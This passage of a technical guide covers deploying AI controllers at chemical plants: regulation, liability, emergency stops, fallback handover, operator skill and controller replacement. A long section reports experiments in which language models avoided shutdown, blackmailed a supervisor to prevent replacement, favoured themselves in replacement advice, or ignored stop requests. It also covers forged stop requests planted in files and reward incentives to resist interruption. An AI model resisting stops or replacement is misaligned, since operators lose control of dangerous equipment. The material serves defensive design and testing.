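The Omnibus partly answers the objection with its exception for AI whose failure would endanger people, but it leaves open whether to assume the other safeguards work when judging that danger. Almost any AI that controls a reactor is a safety component if those safeguards are ignored, but almost none is if they are assumed to work.

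A plant can avoid much of this argument by limiting the AI. The maximum setpoint of 165 °C given earlier keeps the reactor well away from the trip as long as the loop and valve work. If the maximum were 175 °C, a valve that stuck shut in the worst disturbance would leave one minute before the trip. Those limits justify the lighter treatment of the first AI, so the approval has to cover them and whoever can change them.

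A third arrangement keeps the conventional trip and adds an AI that can only stop the reaction earlier. If the hazard analysis claims no risk reduction from the AI, the AI needs no SIL. It may still be a safety component under the AI Act, because the test includes its intended purpose. The Act's definitions, as marked up in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), count sales material as evidence of that purpose. An optimiser could therefore become a safety component if its supplier advertises it as preventing accidents.

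### Who is liable after a change

Suppose version 7 overheats the reactor and injures someone. If the supplier issued the update, or designed the AI to learn in this way, the supplier is the obvious party to pursue. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the foreseeable hazards of intended learning. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make the manufacturer liable for defects caused by updates or continued learning within its control. But the directive compensates only individuals, including for damage to private property. A company has to rely mainly on its contract to recover the cost of a wrecked reactor or lost production.

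If the plant's engineers made the change, their employer may now count as the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. This happens when a change that the original manufacturer did not plan creates or increases a risk and requires, for example, a new protective device that alters the safety control system. Anyone who modifies machinery will therefore have to assess the risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Retraining the controller within the supplier's limits would not normally count as such a change, but raising the maximum setpoint so far that the reactor needs another interlock could.

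The AI Act's test is broader and covers any unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters the purpose it was assessed for. Changes that the supplier specified and documented at the first assessment don't count, which is another reason to set ranges for learned values.

A buyer is in the worst position if it turns an ordinary AI controller into a safety component, because it then takes on the supplier's duties under the AI Act. The original supplier must normally provide documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Buyers of general AI controllers should check for this restriction before they sign.

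The plant's operator keeps its duties as an employer no matter who changed the software. It should also keep its records for longer than the one and five years set by the machinery law, because an injured person can generally bring a claim under the new directive up to ten years after the product went on the market or was last substantially modified.

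## Stopping the controller and taking back the plant

Even an approved controller sometimes has to come out of service, for an update or because an operator distrusts what it is doing. People call this "shutting down the AI", which can mean three different actions.

An operator can disconnect the AI, so that the basic control system ignores its commands and the plant keeps running under ordinary control. Somebody can also bring the whole plant to a safe state, which on the example reactor means stopping the feed while the coolant keeps flowing. The third option is to cut the power, and the outcome then depends on the equipment's design. A cooling valve that closes when it loses power lets the reactor overheat. If a spring opens the valve instead, coolant keeps flowing to the reactor as long as the coolant pump still has power.

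An operator who distrusts the AI should be able to disconnect it without stopping the plant. Otherwise, operators will put up with odd behaviour for longer than they should. At the butadiene column described earlier, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, so the rules should include that permission in advance. The disconnect switch should be in the basic control system so that it works even if the AI's own software doesn't respond.

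### Stop categories and the emergency button

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Schneider Electric, an equipment maker, summarises them in its guidance.

| Category | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | A fan coasts to a standstill |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | A robot arm brakes first |
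| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | A robot arm holds a heavy part in place |

According to a JVL motor manual that quotes the standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, chosen on the basis of a risk assessment. None of the three stop categories describes disconnecting an AI while the plant keeps running.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets the rules for the emergency stop. A single human action must trigger it, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. It must stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The stop must not create new hazards, and the person at the button must not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it.

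A process plant's emergency shutdown comes under IEC 61511 instead, but these rules are still a good test of one. An emergency button on the example reactor fails the test if it cuts power to a cooling valve that closes when it loses power, because the operator would have to think about the effect on the reaction before pressing it. The button also fails if the AI's software has to carry out the stop. *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC, gives the minimum reliability for the stop circuit as SIL 1 or its equivalent for machinery, and few AI controllers could be shown to meet that.

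One button normally stops the whole machine. The standard allows exceptions where stopping all linked equipment could create further hazards. The example reactor shares its coolant supply with a neighbour, so its button must not stop the shared pump.

### Why an abrupt stop can be dangerous

Unlike a driverless metro train, a chemical plant can't deal with most trouble by stopping, because shutdowns and restarts are risky, as Alhazmi points out.

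Half of the process safety incidents in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, according to a digest on the subject from the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. If a refinery spends 5% of its time on these events, incidents are 19 times as frequent per hour during them as in normal operation. The digest also cites a 1992 review of large property losses for the figure that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. This figure is hard to interpret, because the digest says that start-ups cause most incidents while taking up little of a plant's life. If "five times" meant per hour, start-ups could cause most incidents only at a plant that spent more than a sixth of its time starting up.

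*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that only three of the 38 major incidents the US Chemical Safety Board had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of continuous equipment, but those three killed 22 people. The extra risk during start-up is therefore uncertain, but it is large enough that nobody should stop a plant just to remove its AI.

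One accident in CSB's digest followed a change of control system. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after upgrading its controls during an outage. A runaway reaction burst a vessel and killed two people. CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and that operators had too little training on the new system. A plant that replaces its AI during a shutdown takes a similar risk if it doesn't properly test the replacement until the restart.

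Equipment that has stopped isn't necessarily safe either. In 2002, a distillation column in Mississippi exploded five weeks after it was shut down, because steam had leaked through closed valves and heated the chemicals left inside. CSB advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, a handbook on start-ups and shutdowns, allows an emergency shutdown to end in a safe state other than the normal idle one.

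### Handing over the example reactor

An operator can start a handover, or a monitor can start one when a reading crosses a threshold. A timer should also start one when fresh commands stop arriving. Each command needs a time stamp because a frozen AI may keep sending the same value.

The AI can also request help, but the plant shouldn't rely on it to do so. In Alhazmi's simulations, the language models could trigger an orderly shutdown, but no run ended in one, not even the three that tripped. The test counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, so this is only weak evidence of how the models would behave in a plant.

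Suppose the AI freezes with the reactor at 160 °C and the valve at 20%. (The reactor in this example has no command filter, since the earlier one would have required at least 30%.) With no disturbance the temperature rises by 2 degrees a minute, which leaves 5 minutes to the AI's limit of 170 °C and 10 minutes to the trip at 180 °C. In the worst disturbance, these times shrink to 3 minutes 20 seconds and 6 minutes 40 seconds. The operator gets only part of that time:

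| Time | Event | No disturbance | Worst disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 min | The AI freezes | 160 °C | 160 °C |
| 2 min | The timer expires and an alarm sounds | 164 °C | 166 °C |
| 3 min | The operator has found the cause | 166 °C | 169 °C |
| 4 min | The operator sets the valve to 60% | 168 °C | 172 °C |
| 8 min | The valve is still at 60% | 160 °C | 168 °C |

So a competent operator who responds in two minutes is too late in the worst disturbance. The temperature alarm at 165 °C would sound 20 seconds before the timer expires, which still doesn't give the operator enough time. CISA warns that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. An automatic fallback should therefore take over first, and the operator should check what it does.

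The fallback controller needs the current temperature, the current setpoint and the valve's actual position. It should not use the AI's last command as the position, because a filter may have changed the command or the valve may have stuck.

A PID loop also needs the right starting value for its integral term, the running total of past error. If the loop has been adding up error while the AI was in charge, that total can be badly wrong. Suppose the AI has held the reactor at 158 °C for an hour while the idle loop still aimed for 160 °C. With the gains used earlier (Kp = 5 and Ki = 1), the total has reached −120, and the loop asks for a valve opening of

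**40 + 5 × (−2) − 120 = −90%.**

The valve shuts. The reactor reaches 170 °C after three minutes and peaks at about 176 °C before the total has recovered.

Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which sets the integral term so that the loop's first command equals the present valve opening:

**integral term = present opening − 40 − 5e**

where e is again the number of degrees above 160 °C. If the valve was 40% open at 158 °C, the integral term starts at +10. The loop's first command is then 40%, and the temperature moves gently up to 160 °C.

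Bumpless transfer suits planned handovers, but an emergency fallback should be free to move the valve at once. If the loop takes over from the frozen AI immediately, with the valve at 20% and the reactor at 160 °C, it starts from an opening that is too small and corrects it gradually. The temperature peaks at about 163 °C, which is acceptable. If the loop takes over only after two minutes of the worst disturbance, the peak is 169.6 °C, just below the limit. In that situation, the plain proportional rule would open the valve straight to 70%, and the reactor would start cooling immediately.

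During the handover, the operator needs to see how much time is left before the plant reaches a limit. Alhazmi's software calculated this for the language models by dividing the distance to each limit by the current rate of change. It reported "stable" if the trend pointed away from the limit or was too small to tell from noise. The operator's screen could show the same figure. At 166 °C and rising by 3 degrees a minute, it would show 1 minute 20 seconds to the AI's limit.

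The AI should then stay disconnected until somebody has found the cause and reconnected it by hand, as with an emergency stop.

### What operators forget

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the abnormal cases to the operator. Those cases demand more skill than routine work, but operators kept their skill by doing the routine work. Better automation therefore gives them less practice before they suddenly have to take over.

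Later evidence supports part of this. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, reports that automation in aircraft left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An operator of the example reactor whose skills had weakened in the same way could still set the valve to 60% but might need longer to work out why the temperature was rising. In an extra minute of diagnosis, it would rise another 2 or 3 degrees.

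In the best-known recent field study, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The review calls the result contested and says that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

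Recent evidence from control rooms is more about how people take over from automatic controls than about long-term loss of skill. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant whose automatic controls failed. In the hardest scenario, the volunteers faced a flood of alarms and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field repaired the cooling. Those whose alarm system filtered out less important alarms kept the reactor from overheating for longer and failed less often than those who saw every alarm. Filtering made no clear difference to failures in the two easier scenarios. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen sped up the response in the easiest scenario but didn't measurably reduce failures in the hardest.

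The experiment suggests that a plant should fix any problems with its alarms before it buys an AI, since a failed AI can set off many alarms at once. The participants were students who had just learned the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a veteran operator after two years of watching an AI.

### The suppliers' answer

Honeywell, by contrast, claims that its agents let less experienced people run a plant as well as a veteran. Borouge's chief operating officer describes the project at Ruwais as "upskilling our people". Neither reports measuring how those people perform when the agents are off.

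The argument can be right overall even if operators lose skill. Suppose 20 upsets a year reach the operator, who mishandles one in ten. If the AI handles 18 of them and the out-of-practice operator mishandles half of the other two, mishandled upsets fall from two a year to one.

But the hazard analysis has to use the operator's new rate of missed alarms. If the example reactor's operator misses one alarm in two instead of one in ten, the trip must cut the risk 50-fold instead of 10-fold, even with the same reactor and the same AI. The trip now has to meet SIL 1.

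A shared failure is also worse when each operator covers a wider area, as Honeywell expects. If the AI freezes on three identical reactors at once, and the operator in the table needs another minute for each, the third reactor reaches 172 °C before anyone touches its valve, even without a disturbance.

Operators can keep some of their skill if the plant runs without the AI on a schedule. Doing this one day in 30 loses about a thirtieth of whatever the AI saves. On a calm day operators practice moving valves, but they need a simulator to practice diagnosis, which evidence from pilots suggests is the first skill to fade. CSB recommends considering simulators for abnormal situations during start-ups and shutdowns, which AIChE says staff at continuous plants may seldom experience.

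### Drilling the stop

Operators can practise disconnecting the AI while the plant is running. With the reactor steady at 160 °C, an engineer sets the valve 5 percentage points below its usual opening and disconnects the AI at the same time. The reactor should warm by about 0.7 °C before the PID loop brings it back to 160 °C. While the AI is disconnected, the engineer sends a different valve command, such as 60%, through the AI's connection to confirm that it doesn't move the valve.

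More dangerous cases belong in the simulator. The crew isn't told whether the AI has frozen, the coolant has warmed or a thermometer has stuck, and has to identify the cause while controlling the temperature. Engineers can test the power cut with water in the vessel, and the complete shutdown at the start of planned maintenance, so that the drill doesn't add another start-up.

Some results mean that the stop no longer works, even if nothing overheated:

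| Result | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| The valve obeys the AI after disconnection | The AI has another path to the valve |
| The valve jumps at the handover | The fallback's integral term doesn't match the valve |
| The reactor warms by 2 degrees instead of 0.7 | The cooling has weakened, or the fallback's settings are wrong |
| The AI reconnects by itself | Nobody has to find the cause first |
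| The crew has to call the supplier | The plant doesn't control its own stop |
| The crew holds the temperature but names the wrong cause | Diagnostic skill is fading |
| Managers keep postponing the drill | Production has come to depend on the AI |

By the 3/n rule, 30 successful drills in a row support the claim that operators miss at most one emergency in ten. Four crews that each drill once a month will complete 30 drills in about eight months. But each crew will have done only seven or eight of them, so any one crew could still be failing about one time in three. The plant should therefore record each crew's results separately. If a crew fails a drill, the AI should only advise during that crew's shifts until the crew passes a repeat drill. If the equipment fails, the same restriction should apply to every shift.

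## Judging whether the controller might act against being stopped or replaced

The drills in the previous section test whether a plant can take back control from an AI that has frozen or failed. In experiments, some AI systems that were working normally have hindered attempts to stop them, which researchers call shutdown resistance. None of those experiments took place in a plant. The reports on the plant trials described earlier contain no examples of this behaviour, but they contain so little about stops that this is weak evidence. To judge the risk, a buyer needs to know what causes the behaviour and whether the same cause could exist in a plant controller.

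### How a score can make a stop worth avoiding

A system that chooses actions by their expected score will avoid being stopped if the stop would lower that score and some available action would prevent it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats co-author Stuart Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't require the system to fear anything or wish to live.

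A reward can also give the controller an incentive to get itself disconnected. The reward suggested earlier for the example reactor subtracts points for distance from 160 °C and for valve movement away from 40%, so it is never above zero. In the worst disturbance, the valve has to stay at 50%, which loses 1 point a minute (0.01 × 10²). If disconnection ends the scoring, an hour in control scores −60 and an hour disconnected scores 0, so the controller would do best by getting itself disconnected. If the designer adds 2 points for every minute in control, the hour in control scores +60 and the controller does best by staying connected, although it would still choose the same valve openings while in control. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the general point that if a shutdown is worth 0, a learner is indifferent to it only when it expects exactly 0 from carrying on.

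Either incentive affects the controller's behaviour only if the controller can predict a disconnection or has experienced disconnections in training, and only if one of its actions changes the chance of disconnection.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may have several goals. Staying in operation may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so the first goal alone isn't enough to infer that the system would resist being stopped. This is a fair objection to claims about AI in general, but it doesn't apply to a controller whose entire reward is a formula about temperature and valve openings, because that formula contains nothing about what people want.

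### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the reactor's AI is considering a change of setpoint. It estimates that the change is worth +10 to the plant with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Leaving things alone is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

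**0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.**

If the AI waits for an operator who never makes a mistake, only a good change goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The AI does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it already believes the change is probably good, because it learns from the operator's decision whether the change is good.

Real operators make mistakes. If the operator decides wrongly with probability ε in either case, waiting is worth

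**(1 − ε) × 0.7 × 10 − ε × 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 13ε.**

With an operator who is wrong one time in ten, that is 5.7, and waiting is still much better than acting. The advantage disappears when ε reaches 6/13, or about 0.46, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic operator, whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake.)

A more confident AI has less reason to wait for the operator. If it is 99% sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, where ε is the operator's error rate. Waiting is now better only if the operator is wrong less than 2% of the time, so the AI no longer has reason to wait for an operator who is wrong one time in ten. This is a risk for a plant, because a controller trained only on a clean reactor would be just as confident on a fouled one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch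 Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain machine, on the other hand, asks so often that it is of little use.

The result also depends on two features that ordinary controllers lack: the machine must aim at whatever benefits the person without being sure what that is, and it must treat the person's decision as information about it. If the machine instead treats the operator as a random event, like lightning, that cancels half of its actions, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting is worth 1, so acting is better. A controller with a fixed reward is in this position. The off-switch game is therefore a design to aim for, and a supplier who cites it should be able to show where the product represents uncertainty about what benefits the person.

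### An operator who keeps overriding the controller

A controller that learns in service poses a further problem because it also learns from every override. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in. The robot comes to prefer sorting because going outside so often brings no reward.

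Suppose the AI on the example reactor earns 10 points a minute at 164 °C and 9 points a minute at 160 °C. After each minute at 164 °C, there is a 50% chance that the operator takes over for the next minute, during which the AI earns nothing. Two common learning methods give different results when trained on this experience.

Sarsa values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of whatever happened next, including an override. Over two minutes, running warm is worth 10 + 5 = 15 and running at 160 °C is worth 18, so the AI learns to stay at 160 °C. Q-learning instead adds the value of the best action available next, even if an override kept the AI from taking it. Running warm is then worth 20, so the AI still prefers it, as if nobody would override it again.

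Orseau and Armstrong call the second result safe interruptibility, meaning that being overridden doesn't teach the AI to avoid or seek overrides. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa doesn't but would with a simple modification. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods, which are widely used in reinforcement learning, have the same weakness as Sarsa.

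If the operator had a good reason to intervene, it was better that the first AI stopped running warm. But the AI learned only that overrides reduce its reward, so it would also benefit from anything else that makes them rarer, such as keeping the temperature just below the point where the operator would notice. The Q-learning AI has the opposite fault, because it learns nothing from the operator's objection and will try to run warm again tomorrow. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct. When operators keep overriding a controller for the same reason, engineers should change the reward to account for that reason or, better, set a limit that does.

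The proof's other conditions don't suit a plant either. The AI has to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. The override also has to fail sometimes at first, with its success rate rising toward 100%, whereas a plant's disconnect switch has to work the first time. An easier way to avoid the problem is to freeze the controller's policy so that it can't learn from overrides.

When several controllers learn together, overriding one can also affect the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory of safe interruptibility to this case, because interruptions can change the joint policy the agents learn. A plant with one learned policy per valve should therefore mark an override of any valve in the data for all of them.

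### Training an agent to be neutral about when it stops

More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed removing the agent's preference for a longer run, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the proposal in 2026. The agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. It tries to do well whether a run lasts two hours or five, but it doesn't prefer five hours to two, so it has no reason to delay a stop.

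Thorstad explains how the training works. The agent earns the most when it chooses at random among the run lengths it could bring about. Cullen and colleagues measure this as

**Neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p**

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, the measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. In small simulated grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend the game, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness.

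Thorstad's main objection is to how Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness. Their measure compares the agent's result only with the best result for a run of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 100. Both get the maximum score for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

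For a plant, the lost performance could itself be a hazard. A trip also ends the controller's run, so if the training treats a trip like any other ending, a neutral controller won't prefer the five-hour run to one that trips after two hours. The designers would have to make it neutral only about stops that people order, and check that it can tell those stops from trips.

### What language models did when told to stop

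The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to Thorstad, thirteen language models were told partway through a list of maths problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

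The rate depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When it gave the shutdown priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the instructions.

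Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) gave its model Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. According to Thorstad, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the system replacing them shared their priorities.

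*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system depends on which system it is told it is. Each model compared the same test scores for an installed system and a slightly better candidate twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often it recommended keeping the installed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. The rate exceeded 40% for 13 of 23 models, and was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

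A neutral judge also tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small, so ordinary caution explains some of these refusals. But the judge changed its answer as the improvement grew, while the most biased models changed theirs much less when placed in the installed role. An explicit instruction to accept replacement cut one Qwen model's rate from 77% to 32%. The models only stated a preference and took no action. A model told that it is the installed system may also simply argue for the side it was given. A low rate can also mean that a model is too deferential. In a test with real product names, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced even by models with lower published scores.

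Under any of these explanations, a plant should not let an AI write the recommendation on whether to replace that AI.

### Stop requests in the middle of a task

The most recent results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven models and 63,000 tests. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of software work in progress and noted what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its authorised operator. Across all models, 0.8% to 3.6% of responses failed to comply, depending on the type of work.

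The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid a forged stop request in a file the model was reading. In that last test, stopping was the mistake. These are the results for five of the models on command-line tasks:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a forged request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
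| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check a stop request, but ignored nearly a quarter of those it couldn't check. It also ignored 31 of the 32 forged requests, so a model that ignores an unsigned request may be doing what a security engineer would want. Gemini stopped far more reliably, but nearly anyone who could write to a file could also stop it.

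Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the records of real developers' conversations, 61% of these failures came after the model had verified the signature. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason. When told to stop and warned that the budget was nearly spent, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". In 77% of the failures in runs without signatures, the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay, so monitoring only for refusals would miss these cases.

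Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands and gave them no opportunity to keep a stop request from being sent, so an agent that persuades its operator never to send one would pass their test perfectly. Other AI models, acting as judges, easily recognised most of the transcripts as tests, although this was less true of the developers' conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use.

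Copying itself to another computer would be a more drastic way for an AI to survive replacement. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims the first evidence that existing systems can complete the whole process, which earlier evaluations had tested only in parts. The systems were assigned this task, so the result is not evidence that a system would copy itself unasked to avoid being replaced.

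### Self-preservation, unfinished work or a confusing test

Researchers disagree about what these results show. Some think the models have learned a tendency to preserve themselves. The best evidence for this is the version of Anthropic's test with no conflicting goals, because replacing the models would not have left any of their tasks undone. But that scenario was artificial, and some models may have reasoned, however badly, that keeping them was in the company's interest.

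Others think the models are mostly trying to finish their work. Palisade told the models it tested to solve problems, and a shutdown would have prevented that. The results from Biyani and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. Of their six requests, telling the model that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three types of work, as expected if the models are trying to finish the task. A plain "Stop now, please", which doesn't mention a shutdown, produced the most failures in the developers' conversations. On command-line tasks, however, the scheduled-shutdown request had the highest failure rate, so the pattern isn't consistent.

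The test instructions may also have been unclear. A team at Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's test with clearer instructions about what to do and which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in all three models the team tested, even when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. He adds that Palisade's remaining problem was largely with one model out of thirteen, which is true of the runs that included an instruction to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted most of the time, and whoever configures a plant's AI may well forget to include it.

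A clear instruction also covers only the case it mentions. A plant can tell an agent to allow shutdown, but it can't list every other way the agent might put its task ahead of the operators' wishes. If a model obeys the instruction, that shows only that the instruction outweighed the task on that occasion, and the model might still put the task first in other cases.

Unfinished work seems to be the best explanation for the AIs' resistance in most of the stop tests, with unclear instructions making it worse. Self-preservation is a more plausible explanation in the replacement experiments. Thorstad asks whether the evidence supports a risk of existential catastrophe and concludes that it falls well short. A much weaker claim is enough to concern a plant operator. If the coolant is failing and the AI carries on with its task after an order to stop, the danger to the reactor is the same whether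 the AI was protecting itself or finishing a batch.

### Three controllers compared

Whether any of this applies to a plant controller depends on whether it has information about the stop, can affect the stop, plans far enough ahead, and can reach other computers.

| | Small policy trained for one plant | Planner like Holon | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has information about the stop | Only if a reading reveals it | If its world model includes the switch | Often, through work orders, logs and messages |
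| Can affect the stop | Only through its valves | Through any equipment it may command | Also through its tools and what it tells operators |
| Plans far enough ahead | Usually minutes or hours | Up to the deadlines in its goals | Can reason about next week's replacement |
| Can reach other computers | No, if its only output is a valve opening | Only if it has been given such a connection | Yes, if its tools include network access |

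**The small policy** is the least worrying, because nothing in the readings it receives represents next month's replacement. Many reinforcement-learning programs also give less weight to later rewards. If a reward loses 1% of its value with each minute of delay, a reward an hour away counts for 55% of its full value, and one a day away for about one two-millionth.

A small policy can still affect whether it is stopped if the rules for stopping it depend on something it controls. Suppose operators may disconnect the AI only after the reactor has stayed within 1 °C of its setpoint for ten minutes. If the AI keeps learning while in use and loses reward when disconnected, it could discover by trial and error, without a theory of mind or a long-range plan, that an unsteady temperature keeps it connected. The remedy is to let operators disconnect the AI at any temperature and have the fallback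 controller steady the reactor.

**A planner like Holon** might act to delay being disconnected. Steunebrink and colleagues want its world model to include the system's own capabilities, such as memory and battery life. Suppose its goal is to keep the reactor between 159 and 161 °C until 18:00, and its model predicts that a disconnection at 17:00 would let the temperature drift. Any permitted action that postpones the disconnection would then improve the plan. Even if the system accepts new goals when it receives them, it might act beforehand to prevent a change it predicts. Steunebrink promised "obedience", but a buyer should still ask how the planner treats a predicted stop. The answer should be that the world model excludes stops and goal changes, or that the planner is not allowed to choose actions in order to influence them.

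**The language-model agent** is the only one of the three for which there is experimental evidence of this behaviour. The evidence comes from software tasks and fictional office scenarios, so the percentages measured there don't transfer to a control room. The conditions may still apply, because a plant agent would also have unfinished tasks, text from many sources and requests whose sender it can't always verify. Its ability to resist replacement depends on its permissions. An agent that can only propose a setpoint within fixed limits can delay a handover by arguing but can't prevent it, while one with an administrator's account on the plant network might be able to prevent it.

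The plant's ability to stop its AI should not depend on any of this. The disconnect switch in the basic control system works without the AI's cooperation, provided that the AI has no access to the switch or its settings. A stop request sent to a language model can let it finish tidily, but it should not count as a safeguard. On paper, GPT-5.6-Sol's 0.3% failure rate would be a 300-fold risk reduction, enough for SIL 2. Without the signature check, its failure rate is 3.7%, which is only a 27-fold reduction, and neither rate was measured in a plant.

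### Testing for it in a plant

Engineers can test whether the AI acts against being stopped or replaced by running it twice in a simulator on the same recorded shift. In one run, the maintenance notes list the AI's replacement at 18:00, and in the other they list a technician repainting a handrail instead. The AI's commands and advice should be the same in both runs. A language model's answers can vary even when its input is identical, so engineers need many runs of each kind to tell a real difference from chance. A small policy that doesn't take the notes as input will pass automatically, so engineers should instead check whether it behaves differently just after operators have overridden it.

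The engineers can also adapt the method that Biyani and colleagues used by inserting signed stop requests into recorded shifts, some during calm operation and some during an upset. By the 3/n rule, 300 representative requests without a failure support a claim that the agent ignores at most one in a hundred. It should count as a failure if the agent keeps issuing commands after the request, even if it has agreed to stop. The engineers should also include forged requests, since an attacker could disrupt the plant if the agent stopped for anyone.

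Neither test covers an AI that influences whether people want to stop it. If the AI summarises alarms and writes the shift report, the operators' opinion of it depends partly on what it includes. Managers should therefore base decisions about stopping or replacing the AI on records it can't edit: the independent temperature log, the command filter's list of corrections, and the operators' own notes.

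## Copying, moving and replacing a controller that has learned

An AI controller can be hard to replace even if it doesn't resist. An engineer can move an ordinary PID loop to new equipment by typing in three gains and a setpoint. An AI controller has more parts to copy, may work on only one reactor, and often belongs to the vendor.

### What a working copy needs

The table lists the parts for version 7 of the example reactor's controller, which follows the rule u = 50 + 6.25e.

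| Part | In version 7 | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The 50 and the 6.25 | There is no controller |
| Memory or world model | Each percent of valve opening removes 0.08 degrees a minute | A planner that starts again from 0.1 overestimates the cooling by a quarter |
| Reward and limits | Stay near 160 °C and below 170 °C | Engineers can't retrain it for the same job |
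| Sensor calibration | Say, a correction for a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low | The copy holds the reactor at 162 °C |
| Software versions | The program that passes commands to the valve | If the old program sends 0.5 for "half open" and the new one expects percent, the valve stays almost shut |
| Record of changes | Engineers left out 40 minutes of bad thermometer data | The next team trains on them |

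Engineers can check a copy by rebuilding it on a spare computer and feeding it the inputs recorded during a shift. If the controller no longer learns, the copy should reproduce every command in that shift's log.

### An exact copy on a twin reactor

Suppose the company builds a second reactor from the same drawings, but its cooling is half as effective. Each percent of valve opening then removes 0.05 degrees a minute instead of 0.1. With an exact copy of the original proportional rule, u = 40 + 5e, the second reactor behaves like the badly fouled reactor described earlier. In the worst disturbance it settles at 172 °C, above the AI's limit.

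Engineers could estimate from recorded motion how the equipment under the AI responds, then translate each command into one that produces the same physical effect. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls this a natural first inclination. On the twin, engineers would double every valve opening, which gives u = 80 + 10e.

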